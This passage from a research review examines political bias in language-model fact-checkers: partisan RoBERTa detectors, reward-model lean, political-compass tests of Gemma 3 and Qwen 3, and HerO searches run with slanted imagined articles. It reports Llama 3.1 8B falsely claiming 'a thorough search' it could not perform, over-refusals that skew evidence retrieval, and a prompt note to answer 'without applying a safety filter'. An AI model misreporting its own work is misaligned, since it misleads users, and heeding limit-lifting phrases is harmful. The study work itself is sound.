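Feng and colleagues propose combining the partisan versions so that the label doesn't depend on a single perspective. The combination reached 90.88% on misinformation, compared with 88.61% for the best partisan version and 88.80% for the original RoBERTa. On hate speech, it reached 90.21%, about 1.4 points above the best single version.

Feng and colleagues credit the gain in accuracy to the range of political perspectives. But combining several models usually raises accuracy even if they have no political differences, because some of their random errors cancel out. Feng and colleagues don't report the comparison needed to show that politics mattered, which would test the partisan combination against an equal number of ordinary RoBERTa copies from separate training runs. The fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues gives a reason for doubt,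 since a majority vote among five runs of one judge did as well there as an elaborate division of roles. The combination was also scored only overall, so it's unclear whether its errors were more even across groups or outlets. It also takes more computation to run and may need people to settle disagreements.

Another proposal is to use the slant deliberately. The partisan versions were generally better at detecting hate speech and misinformation from the opposing side, so a program meant to find white supremacist posts might benefit from extra training on text by critics of white supremacy. That could suit a narrow moderation task, but a fact-checker that handles claims from every party has no single opposing side to train against. Feng and colleagues are wary of filtering slanted text out of the training data, the more obvious remedy, because it risks censorship and could exclude people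 from political debate.

### How far the result applies to newer models

Qwen3-4B has about thirty times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and its political leanings didn't come from training concentrated on partisan text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified only about 5% of the documents in four pretraining collections as left-leaning or right-leaning. Feng and colleagues show that slanted text can change a model's errors, but not how large the effect is in a model trained on a normal mixture of text.

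The RoBERTa detectors labelled each item using only their training, without retrieved evidence. The nearest equivalent in a modern system is a model that judges a claim from parametric knowledge alone. A model's own lean has less room to affect the verdict when the model reads a page that directly contradicts the claim, although it may still have affected which page the model chose.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) used the same hate-speech data with newer models, but changed the prompt instead of the training. They had the models adopt politically extreme personas (fictional characters) before judging content. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they labelled content harmful. Personas agreed more with others of the same ideology, especially in the larger models. On a task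 about political targets, they tended to defend their own side.

Other results suggest that such effects are modest. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) reports that personas played only a small role in classifying hateful memes. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in *Navigating the digital spectrum* and found that a persona affected hate-speech detection less than model size or the group under attack did. Neither study quite repeats the RoBERTa experiment, because a persona is an instruction instead of further training, and a model that can imitate a partisan judge on request may not judge that way by default.

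### Pretraining or later training?

Current chat models also differ from RoBERTa in that, after pretraining, developers fine-tune them on example conversations and on human preferences between answers. One common method is to train a reward model, a program that learns to score answers as people would, and then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that favour one political side, the chat model could acquire a lean that has little to do with its pretraining text.

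In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three publicly available reward models for political bias. They used 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and written by GPT-3.5. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was widest in the largest model, but the models also differed in their training data and methods.

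Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models without human preferences. They started from Pythia, a family of models that had only been pretrained, and trained the reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, covering everyday facts, science, common misconceptions and FEVER's Wikipedia claims, and removed the few political items they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the new reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher. Wording patterns might explain this for the one dataset generated by language models, but not for the other three.

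This matters for fact-checking because developers often fine-tune models in much the same way, on claims labelled true or false. It also shows that a lean can appear without any training on human preferences. Fulay and colleagues do not settle what causes it. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes. On climate, at least, part of the explanation may be that left-leaning statements are more often consistent with the scientific evidence, in which case a model that learned to reward truth would correctly score them higher.

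Part of a reward model's behaviour comes from the model its developers built it on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained models. When they trained reward models from both families on the same 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. It largely disappeared with about 100,000 preferences or more, but remained in a pair that other researchers had trained on 630,000 by a different method. The outcome of preference training therefore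 depends partly on pretraining. However, these are general values, not party positions, and a difference between two families can't explain a lean that both share.

The strongest evidence that later training causes the political lean comes from comparing models before and after that training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put policy questions from a large survey of American voters to both versions of three models. On their scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged −3.06. The pretrained versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored within about a point of the centre, while Llama 3.1 70B was already at −1.73. After later training, all three scored near −2.75, and Qwen had moved furthest, by 3.4 points. They conclude that later training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it.

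However, pretrained models often ignore instructions or write incoherently, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that such noise could make their political lean look weaker than it is. Aldahoul and colleagues partly guarded against this by reversing the order of the answers. They excluded one model that always chose whichever answer came first, and the other three mostly gave the same answers in both orders, so their answers weren't random. Those answers were still a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions, and a score near the centre can't show whether a model had no political slant or several that cancelled out.

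Llama 3.1 8B seems to be a case of several. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave its pretrained version the openings of 84 sentences to complete. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The chat version answered political prompts with balanced overviews. Tam also measured activity inside both versions along a direction that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The chat version's scores covered less than a quarter of the pretrained version's range, but the direction was still there, and Tam concludes that later training had disconnected it from the output without removing it. (Tam found the direction using the chat version, so the pretrained version's scores can't be read as left or right.)

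Tam suggests that chat models show a political lean on questionnaires partly because the questions force a choice and don't allow a balanced answer. Fact-checking also forces a choice of verdict, even if one option is Not Enough Evidence. A model that writes an even-handed summary of a political dispute could therefore still lean when it has to pick a label.

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in both pretraining and later training data. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining collections they examined, and 4.5 and 6.3 to one in two collections used for the later training of OLMo 3, an open model. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the text closely matched those of the models trained on it, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before later training,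 which they take as a sign that pretraining had established the pattern.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that models' political opinions come more from pretraining than from later training. It compares models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those in documents from large text collections. For two versions of an earlier OLMo, the correlations with its own pretraining text were 0.57 and 0.63, while there was no significant correlation with the later training data.

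Neither correlation is strong evidence of causation. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, the positions in the pretraining collections are so similar that a model would probably match a collection it was not trained on. In the study by Xu and colleagues, most models correlated with collections they were not trained on.

The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. Pretraining supplies partisan material from both sides, with more from the left, and later training makes the model's answers more consistent and, on questionnaires, more left-leaning. No one yet knows how much each stage contributes to a fact-checker's mistakes. Researchers could find out by repeating the RoBERTa experiment with a current model, varying the political mix of the pretraining text and the preference data separately, and comparing verdicts on the same claims and evidence.

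## Political questionnaires given to Qwen 3 and Gemma 3

A model needs a fairly stable political lean to push verdicts in a consistent direction, and it isn't obvious that small models have one. Debevc and colleagues gave the political compass test to eight chat models: Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. They also measured how much the results depended on how they asked the questions. ClaimCheck runs on one of the eight, Qwen3-4B.

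The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, the order and labelling of the answers, and the language, using 14 languages. They ran each model at full precision and at two levels of compression, which stores the parameters with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper graphics card. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sampled 300 for each model and compression level, spread evenly over the options, and gave the model all 62 statements each time. Compression had the least effect of these factors.

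### How the test turns answers into a position

The test consists of statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. The test's owners don't publish the formula that turns the answers into economic and social scores, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random answers to its website and worked out from the results how many points each answer adds. When they tested their formula on 50 sets they had held back, its typical error was about 0.003 points.

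They found that 18 statements affect the economic score and 43 the social score, while one, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, affects neither. Because there are fewer economic statements, each carries more weight, and moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for the social score. The economic score is therefore noisier. If someone answered at random, its standard deviation would be about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for the social score. Gemma 3 12B's average score was 2.73 points left of the economic centre. About one random test in six would land at least that far from the centre on either side, so a single result of that size would be weak evidence of a lean.

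The test dates from 2001, and Debevc and colleagues know of no substantial revision since. A score of zero, the centre of the scale, needn't match the average voter's views in any country, then or now.

### Uncertainty and sensitivity to prompts

Instead of having the model write an answer, Debevc and colleagues read off the probability it gave to each of the four options and calculated the expected score. This let them separate two sources of variation. If *C* is the score on one axis and *s* is the prompt, then

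Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*]).

The term E[Var(*C* | *s*)] is the model's uncertainty, meaning how much its score would vary if it answered the same prompt many times. Var(E[*C* | *s*]) is its sensitivity to prompts, meaning how much its expected score changes with the wording or format. A model that is equally likely to answer "agree" or "disagree" under every wording has only the first kind of variation, while one that always agrees under one wording and always disagrees under another has only the second.

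Testers often make a model return its most probable answer every time, which hides its uncertainty. Debevc and colleagues found that for the larger models this left the total variation roughly unchanged, because the scores became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A model tested this way with a single prompt can seem to have a firm opinion that would disappear if the prompt were worded differently.

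*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how large such changes could be. Mistral 7B's economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 when the prompt asked how it "perceives" each statement instead of asking for its "perspective". When the model wrote short opinion pieces instead of choosing multiple-choice answers, it went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with 23 of the 62 statements. No statement changed in the opposite direction.

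Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 were also sensitive to wording. Debevc and colleagues placed notes before the statements, one of which told the model to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversational tests, this note moved social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction. Some of the largest changes were greater agreement with statements about racial superiority, one-party states and astrology. The models were probably agreeing with whatever statement they were given rather than becoming more authoritarian.

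The direction of the lean seems more consistent than its size. Röttger and colleagues found that Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every rewording of the multiple-choice question they tried. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test because models lean the same way across different questionnaires. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) also reports a left-libertarian lean in the arguments that eight models raised in free text, although its three measures of the lean ranked the models somewhat differently.

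### Why a small model can look moderate

Random answers average out to the centre, because leftward and rightward answers cancel. Answers driven by the format can do the same, but only if the tester varies the format. A model that always picks the first option will strongly disagree with everything when the list starts with "strongly disagree". Debevc and colleagues calculated that this would give a social score of 4.36, well into authoritarian territory, even though the model had ignored every statement. They therefore reversed the order of the answers in some prompts and the order of the letters or numbers attached to them in others. With these versions averaged, a preference for a position or a letter also lands at the centre. (A model that always agrees, wherever "agree" appears, can still score away from it.)

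A central score can therefore mean moderate opinions, strong opinions that cancel out, or answers that don't depend on the statements. To tell these apart, Debevc and colleagues measured how often the model's most probable answer moved its score in the left-libertarian direction, where chance is exactly 0.50. They also measured how often that answer was one of the two "strongly" options.

| Model | Leftward answers, economic | Libertarian answers, social | "Strongly" answers, economic |
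|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre even though it gave "strongly" answers to about four in five economic statements. Those answers pointed left exactly as often as right, as one would expect from a model that responds mainly to the format.

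About 10 of Qwen3-4B's 18 economic answers point left, where guessing would give 9. Gemma 3 27B averages about 13. Qwen3-4B may have a weaker lean, or a similar lean that it expresses less consistently. Suppose a model answers a share *e* of the statements according to their content, a share *d* of those answers point left, and it guesses the rest. The overall share pointing left is then *ed* + (1 − *e*)/2. If *d* is 0.71, an *e* of only 0.24 produces Qwen3-4B's score of 0.55. Qwen3-4B would then lean as far left as Gemma 3 27B on the roughly one quarter of statements it answered according to their content.

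The results with political personas fit this explanation. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a left-libertarian, its leftward share on economics rose from 0.71 to 0.84. The same instruction raised Qwen3-4B's share only from 0.55 to 0.56, which suggests that its answers probably depend little on what the statements say.

The models were also told to be centrist, which is roughly what a builder might do to make a fact-checker neutral. Gemma 3 27B's share of "strongly" answers on economics then fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left. On social questions, the direction hardly changed. The instruction mostly made the answers milder, which may not help much in fact-checking because a verdict of Refuted has no milder form.

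### Language and written-out reasoning

Changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Personas had a much larger effect. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of free markets. Personas also kept roughly the same positions relative to each other in every language. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models apply a broadly shared set of political associations, which translation and uneven training shift slightly.

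Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, interpret such differences as ideological. They tested seven models in 14 languages with 11 prompt wordings, and found that answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often departed from the general left-libertarian pattern. In Turkish, the eight-billion-parameter Aya Expanse scored as right-wing and authoritarian. But their prompts list the answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and they don't describe reversing the list. A model that picks the first option more often in some languages than in others could produce such differences without any change in ideology.

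Reasoning made Qwen 3 more consistent. In English-only tests, Debevc and colleagues had the models write an answer before choosing an option, with Qwen's reasoning mode on or off. They compared the two modes at four model sizes under six conditions, five of them with a persona. With reasoning on, social scores varied less between prompts in all 24 comparisons, typically by a little under half, and economic scores varied less in 16.

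Reasoning also shifted the economic score left by an average of 0.33 points, while its effect on the social score differed between models. The two modes used different settings for randomness and length, so reasoning may not explain all of these differences. ClaimCheck keeps reasoning on, but the table's figures for Qwen3-4B come from tests without it, so ClaimCheck's model may have a steadier lean than 0.55 suggests.

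### Do larger models lean further left?

Two German studies reached similar conclusions with a different questionnaire, the Wahl-O-Mat, which a German government agency publishes to help voters compare parties. It has 38 policy statements, to which users answer yes, neutral or no. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) tested five models on the version for the 2024 European election. Llama 3 70B never answered "neutral", and in German its agreement was 88.2% with the Greens and 21.1% with the far-right AfD. Smaller models took less distinct positions. In English, Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" so often that the Wahl-O-Mat couldn't match it with any party.

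*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for the 2025 German federal election and added a left–right score. The score averages the positions of the five parties in parliament, from −1 for Die Linke on the left to 1 for the AfD on the right, weighted by how well each party matched the model. On average, models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion scored 14%, and larger ones scored 22%.

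Part of this trend could come from inconsistency in the small models. The Wahl-O-Mat gives one point when a model and a party agree, half a point when only one of them is neutral, and nothing when they disagree. A model that is always neutral gets half a point from every party that takes a side, and a model that answers at random gets the same on average. Either would match all the parties about equally and score close to zero. A larger model could therefore score further left only because it takes sides or answers more consistently.

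The scale also puts the Greens in the middle, so a model that agreed only with them would score zero. The German parliament elected in 2025 scores 37% to the right, so zero isn't the centre of German opinion.

The effect of language in these studies is also hard to interpret. Exler and colleagues found an average lean of 15.0% in English and 13.5% in German, where the models gave neutral answers more often. They attribute the difference to political preferences that depend on the language. But neutral answers by themselves pull the score towards zero, and Rettenberger and colleagues had found more neutral answers in English. The two studies may disagree because they used different prompts and statements.

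Debevc and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of model size because their count of leftward answers has a known chance level. The count rises with size in both families, so larger models express a left-libertarian lean more consistently. It is less clear whether their opinions are also further left. With only four sizes in each family, neither result establishes a general rule.

### From questionnaires to judgements

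Debevc and colleagues then tested whether political personas changed how the models classified text. They used 13,320 posts, half hateful, divided equally among ten target groups. Changing the persona, its wording or the introductory note typically moved the average probability of "hateful" by 0.02 to 0.14. These effects are modest, but the average covers all ten groups, so a persona that made a model stricter about attacks on Muslims and more lenient about attacks on Christians could leave the average unchanged.

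A model with a central compass score can still be much better at catching hateful posts about some groups than others. In the results for separate groups, which Debevc and colleagues report only without personas, Qwen3-4B caught 52% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people but only 24% of those about Muslims. Some posts may be harder to classify. When scored on how well they separated hateful posts from harmless ones, all eight models did best on posts about LGBTQ+ people or Christians and worst on posts about women or Black people. Still, no one could have predicted the gap from Qwen3-4B's answers about markets and authority. Debevc and colleagues leave a direct comparison of compass scores and group results to a later version of the paper.

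Other persona experiments give mixed results. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, personas from the same quarter of the political compass agreed about hateful memes only slightly more than personas from different quarters (0.863 against 0.851, where 1 is perfect agreement). Civelli and colleagues found a larger effect with posts attacking political groups, all labelled hateful. With a left-wing persona, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more attacks on every group, including Republicans (51% against 41% with a right-wing persona). Unlike the 8B model, Llama 3.1 70B was partisan, with left-wing personas flagging more attacks on liberals and right-wing personas flagging more attacks on Republicans.

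Debevc and colleagues' sentiment test is closer to fact-checking because each item has a right answer that doesn't depend on the reader's politics. The models had to decide whether a debate topic was worded for or against its subject. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, and the centrist persona lowered it by about 3. Even without personas, larger models had trouble with topics such as voter photo ID and abstinence-only sex education, where the right answer seemed to conflict with their political lean. The test had only 30 topics, so a ten-point drop is about three topics.

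A compass score is a poor guide to verdicts partly because opposite leans on different subjects can cancel out, so a model with a central score can still misjudge claims about each subject. The model also takes the test without being given evidence, whereas a fact-checker usually works from retrieved pages. A model whose answers strongly favour regulation may still read an unemployment figure correctly. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on the task people will use them for and limiting any conclusion to that task. For a fact-checker, that means giving the model claims to investigate and comparing what it finds and decides.

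## Llama 3.1 8B told to search for one side

Bakke and Heggelund tested how a slanted model affects a fact-checker's verdicts by telling Llama 3.1 8B to argue for or against each of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set. They used its arguments to search for evidence, then compared the resulting evidence and verdicts.

### How HerO searches with imagined articles

The fact-checker was HerO, a system of openly available models that Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HerO at AVeriTeC*. HerO's model writes passages from an imagined fact-checking article, which serve as search text, like Fathom's guessed answers. These passages usually take a position because they have to say something about what happened, whereas the search queries that ClaimCheck's model writes can be short and neutral. The standard prompt lets the model choose whether to support the claim, refute it, or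 describe the evidence as conflicting or insufficient.

The model writes eight passages for each claim, with some randomness so that they differ. A sparse retriever uses the claim and the passages to pick out 10,000 sentences (5,000 in Bakke and Heggelund's lighter version). A dense retriever then averages its numerical representations, *g*, of the claim *c* and each passage *d* to get the query:

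*v* = [*g*(*c*) + *g*(*d*₁) + … + *g*(*d*₈)] / 9

The claim therefore makes up only a ninth of this query. HerO keeps the ten sentences closest to the query, and for each one a model writes a question that the sentence could answer. The verdict model reads the claim with the ten questions and answers, writes a justification and picks a label. It is not given the imagined articles, so a slant in them can affect the verdict only by changing which sentences HerO finds.

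The imagined articles draw on what the model learned in training. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of the method and checked whether the imagined text contained any sentence that followed from the annotators' evidence. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did for 53.8% of AVeriTeC claims. With GPT-4o-mini, the verdicts scored 37.0 on macro-F1 for claims where the text contained such a sentence and 30.3 for the rest. Searching with the claim alone scored 33.9 across all claims. The result suggests that imagined articles help least on topics underrepresented in the training data, although claims a model knows nothing about may be harder under any method.

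### Verdicts from memory

In Bakke and Heggelund's first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote three questions about each claim, answered them from memory without searching, and chose a verdict.

| Verdict | AVeriTeC's label | Llama without evidence | HerO with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 122 | 99 | 142 |
| Refuted | 305 | 133 | 334 |
| Conflicting Evidence | 38 | 33 | 12 |
| Not Enough Evidence | 35 | 235 | 12 |

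The two sets of verdicts agreed on 31.2% of claims, which is not far above the 25% or so expected by chance given the totals for each verdict. HerO refuted 81.2% of the claims that Llama refuted from memory, compared with 66.8% of all claims. The published percentages imply that HerO agreed with only 38 of Llama's 99 Supported verdicts.

Llama answered Not Enough Evidence on the Sean Connery claim. It wrote that it had found no credible source after "a thorough search", although it could not search. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, the hoax letter came from Scoopertino, a site that makes up news about Apple.

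The evidence may not explain the whole difference between 235 and 12. Akhtar and colleagues describe the verdict model in HerO's 8B version as fine-tuned, while Bakke and Heggelund used the ordinary chat model for the run without evidence. Only 9.2% of AVeriTeC's training claims are labeled Not Enough Evidence, so fine-tuning on them would teach a model to use that label sparingly. Fine-tuning can change many verdicts. In the original HerO, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 54.0% to 75.2% with the same retrieval method.

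### Articles for and against each claim

For the second experiment, Bakke and Heggelund restored the search and changed only the prompt for the imagined articles. They compared HerO's standard prompt with three others, which told Llama to support the claim, refute it or give a balanced account.

They measured the overlap between searches with the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents that both searches found divided by the number that at least one found. For example, if two searches return ten documents each and share six, they return 14 different documents in total, so the index is 6/14, or 0.43.

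The overlap index was lowest between the supporting and refuting searches (0.42) and highest between the refuting and balanced ones (0.56). Bakke and Heggelund say that about half of the documents were unique to each perspective, but this overstates the difference. Two searches that each return ten documents and share six of them have an index of 0.43. If the searches returned equal numbers of documents, an index of 0.42 to 0.56 means that each pair shared roughly 59% to 72% of them.

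Some of the remaining difference would have occurred without any slant, since running the same prompt twice would produce different articles and probably some different documents. Bakke and Heggelund don't report how much the documents from two such runs overlap, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from their instructions.

They also suggest that the balanced and refuting searches may be similar because of a built-in preference for critical evidence. The claims themselves could also explain the similarity, since AVeriTeC labels 61% of them Refuted, and an accurate, balanced article about a false claim would be mostly critical.

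The verdicts changed much less than the evidence. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Imagined articles | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Not Enough Evidence | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 142 | 334 | 12 | 12 | 0.518 |
| Supporting | 162 | 314 | 12 | 12 | 0.480 |
| Refuting | 142 | 330 | 16 | 12 | 0.490 |
| Balanced | 141 | 334 | 9 | 16 | 0.522 |

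Supporting articles produced 20 more Supported verdicts and 20 fewer Refuted ones, a shift of four percentage points. Refuting articles slightly reduced the number of Refuted verdicts. The AVeriTeC score, the stricter measure that also tests the evidence, stayed between 0.48 and 0.522.

### Refusing to argue for a claim

Llama sometimes refused to write the article, and almost all of its refusals came when the prompt asked it to support the claim. It refused at least once on 94 of the 500 claims under the supporting prompt, compared with 2 under the refuting prompt, 2 under the balanced one and 5 under the standard one. When told to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, it replied that it couldn't assist with the request.

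Developers train chat models to decline requests that could cause harm, and it is reasonable for a model to decline to write an article promoting a health falsehood. But HerO uses the article only as a search query, and no reader sees it. If the model writes the rebuttal but not the defence, HerO searches for evidence against the claim with a detailed article and for evidence in its favour with a one-line refusal. If the claim is true or partly true, the search is then more likely to miss the evidence for it.

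Some of the refusals may have nothing to do with safety. One claim was that leaked documents showed the Trump administration accusing the singer Billie Eilish of destroying the country. Llama answered that it could not verify this, which could be a sensible way to avoid inventing evidence. Bakke and Heggelund counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am unable to", so their figure of 94 combines safety refusals with answers of this kind.

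Llama also refused only some of the articles for an affected claim, on average between two and three of the eight. In total it refused 214 of the 4,000 supporting articles, compared with only 0.1% under the standard prompt. But the standard prompt lets the model avoid defending a claim by writing a critical article instead, and a count of refusals doesn't include those cases.

Bakke and Heggelund don't break down the 94 claims by party, subject or correct verdict, so it's unknown whether the refusals favour one political side. If nearly all the claims were false, the refusals would have done little harm. Differences between groups are worth checking for, because *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined to produce stereotypes about Mexican people but listed some about French people. A fact-checker that refused as unevenly could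 lose supporting searches for claims about some groups and not others.

### Stable totals and stable verdicts

Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verdict step is "remarkably robust" to changes in the evidence. Their totals can't establish this, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose slanted articles turn 40 Refuted verdicts into Supported and 40 Supported verdicts into Refuted. The totals stay the same, but 80 claims have a different verdict. If the first 40 claims came from one party and the other 40 from its opponent, the checker would have become badly biased toward the first party, and the totals wouldn't show it. Counting the claims whose verdict changed would reveal this, but Bakke and Heggelund report agreement between verdicts only for the first experiment.

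The results suggest that the totals don't reflect every change. With refuting articles, no total moved by more than four claims, yet the AVeriTeC score fell by 2.8 points, or 14 claims. Some of those claims may have lost credit because of weaker evidence rather than a wrong verdict, although the average evidence score did not change.

Bakke and Heggelund also trace one claim through all four prompts: that the Republican politician Matt Gaetz was part of a company that had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud. AVeriTeC labels the claim Refuted. The company was VITAS, which Gaetz's father had helped to found. It was sold in 2004, and the Justice Department sued it in 2013 without naming the father as a defendant. The verdict was Conflicting Evidence with the supporting articles, Refuted with the refuting and balanced ones, and Not Enough Evidence with the standard ones. Only one of these three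 verdicts rejects the accusation, though Bakke and Heggelund say that they differ slightly.

The slant in the articles can't fully explain these differences. The balanced and standard searches used nearly identical questions and returned the same top four passages in the same order, but led to different verdicts. Either the lower-ranked passages changed the verdict or the verdict model was unstable. Pavlíček and colleagues found that their nine-billion-parameter model could give different verdicts to identical requests, so a proper test would run each prompt several times.

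The question-writing step also introduced an error. One passage stated that "Gaetz", meaning Matt Gaetz's father, still worked at VITAS during the alleged fraud. Under all four prompts, Llama turned this into a question about "Matt Gaetz's company, VITAS". The verdict model was therefore given a false assumption about the son, whichever side the search favored.

### Why the totals barely moved

Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verdict model may rely on a few key passages, or that the different documents may have much the same meaning. Both explanations are plausible, especially since the searches shared more than half of their documents.

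Less reassuringly, the verdict model may make too little use of the evidence. In *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B using evidence from an improved search gave the right verdict on 58.8% of the development claims, while always answering Refuted would have been right on 61.0%. A model that refuted most claims regardless of the evidence would also look robust in Bakke and Heggelund's experiment. To test for this, one could replace the evidence for some claims with passages that point to the opposite verdict and see whether the model's answer changes.

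The evidence scores can't show whether slanted articles written by Llama 3.1 8B change the retrieved evidence either. In the original HerO tests, adding the model's imagined articles raised the score for retrieved answers only from 0.260 to 0.275, so slanting them could do little to lower it. The score also depends on matching words. Akhtar and colleagues replaced it in 2025 because it agreed poorly with human judgements and penalised valid evidence that differed from the annotators'.

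HerO also had an easier search than it would have on the live web, because it looks for evidence in a fixed store. Schlichtkrull and colleagues collected an average of 955 documents per claim for this store. They ran Google searches based on the claim and on the annotators' questions and answers, then added the pages the annotators had used. Even when HerO searches with a slanted article, the collection should therefore already contain the right evidence, though in the 2024 version text extraction had failed on at least one of the annotators' pages for 297 of the 500 development claims. On the live web, a slanted query also affects which pages the checker has to choose from.

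Separating the search from the verdict probably also helped HerO. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used invented facts and small collections of short documents to test agents in which one model searches, reads and answers, so a wrong idea given at the start stays in the model's context throughout. A wrong hypothesis from the user lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, largely because its searches found evidence against the hypothesis much less often. GLM-5 found that evidence as often as before but still lost 21.2 points. Three Claude models showed no loss. These models are much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, but ClaimCheck resembles the agents in that its later modules read what the earlier ones wrote.

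Bakke and Heggelund's prompts also slanted the articles for or against every claim, whoever made it, whereas a politically biased model would favour one side's claims and work against the other's. The effect of such a bias can be roughly estimated from their results. If party A's claims all went through the supporting prompt and party B's through the refuting prompt, and the verdicts on both shifted as much as they did for the average claim, party A's share of Supported verdicts would be about four percentage points higher than B's, and its share of Refuted verdicts about three points lower. A model's own lean would probably slant the articles less than an explicit instruction does, but verdicts on contested political claims might be easier to sway than those on the average claim.

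### Collecting evidence from several perspectives

Bakke and Heggelund propose that future fact-checkers collect evidence from several perspectives, particularly on controversial claims. HerO could do this by running supporting and refuting searches and passing both sets of results to the verdict model. Refusals would then matter more than they do under the standard prompt, because the program would have to prompt for support on every claim. Running both searches would also be slower, since finding evidence took about six of the 6.6 hours that the original HerO needed for 500 claims.

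*Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) tests a simpler version that searches with the claim and its opposite. This should avoid many of the refusals, because the claim itself is the supporting query and a model has to write only the opposing one. The table shows the accuracy of five models on AVeriTeC.

| Model | Google, claim only | Google, both | Wikipedia, claim only | Wikipedia, both |
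|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 45.3% | 49.5% | 42.4% | 46.3% |
| Mistral Large | 39.9% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 35.8% | 38.9% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.5% | 38.3% | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.4% | 44.4% | 37.9% | 34.0% |

The second search raised every model's accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 points with Google results, but lowered it for three of the five models with Wikipedia. All of these scores are well below what always answering Refuted would achieve, so it's hard to know whether the second search would help a more accurate checker.

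The method also has flaws that may have weakened it. One printed example turns the claim that 5% of perinatal deaths are due to low birth weight into the claim that 95% are not, which means the same thing. Taken literally, the published formula for merging the results discards every sentence that both searches found, which could include the most relevant evidence.

Finding evidence on both sides doesn't ensure that a model will use it well. Xiao and Yu told some of their agents to look for counter-evidence or to read both sides. In some cases the agents opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. In other cases they became more accurate with little change in what they opened.

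A trial of this approach should compare the two-sided search with a search that uses the claim and a paraphrase of it, because two searches can find useful documents that one would miss, whatever their slant. To show whether the two-sided search reduces political bias, the trial would also have to compare error rates for claims from each side.

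## Retrievers given left-worded, right-worded and dialect queries

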